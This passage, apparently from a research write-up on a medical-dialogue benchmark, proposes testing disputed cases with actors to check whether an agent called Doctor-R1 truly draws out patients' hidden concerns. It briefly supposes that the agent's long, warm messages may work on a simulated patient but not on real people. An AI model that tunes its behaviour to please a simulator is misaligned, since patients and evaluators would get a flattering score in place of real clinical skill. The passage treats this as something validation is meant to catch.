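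Finally, a benchmark can help researchers decide what to test with people. Time with actors and patients is limited, so it is best used where the simulation leaves the most doubt. Researchers could start with the 130 intervention cases that either the human clinician or Doctor-R1 resolved, but not both. Actors could play a sample of these cases for both the clinician and the agent, along with some cases that both resolved and some that neither did. If the agent's short questions lead an actor to reveal the hidden concern but don't work on the simulator, the gate needs repair. If its long, warm messages work on the simulator but not on the actor, the agent isn't ready for a trial with patients, even if it scored well on the benchmark.
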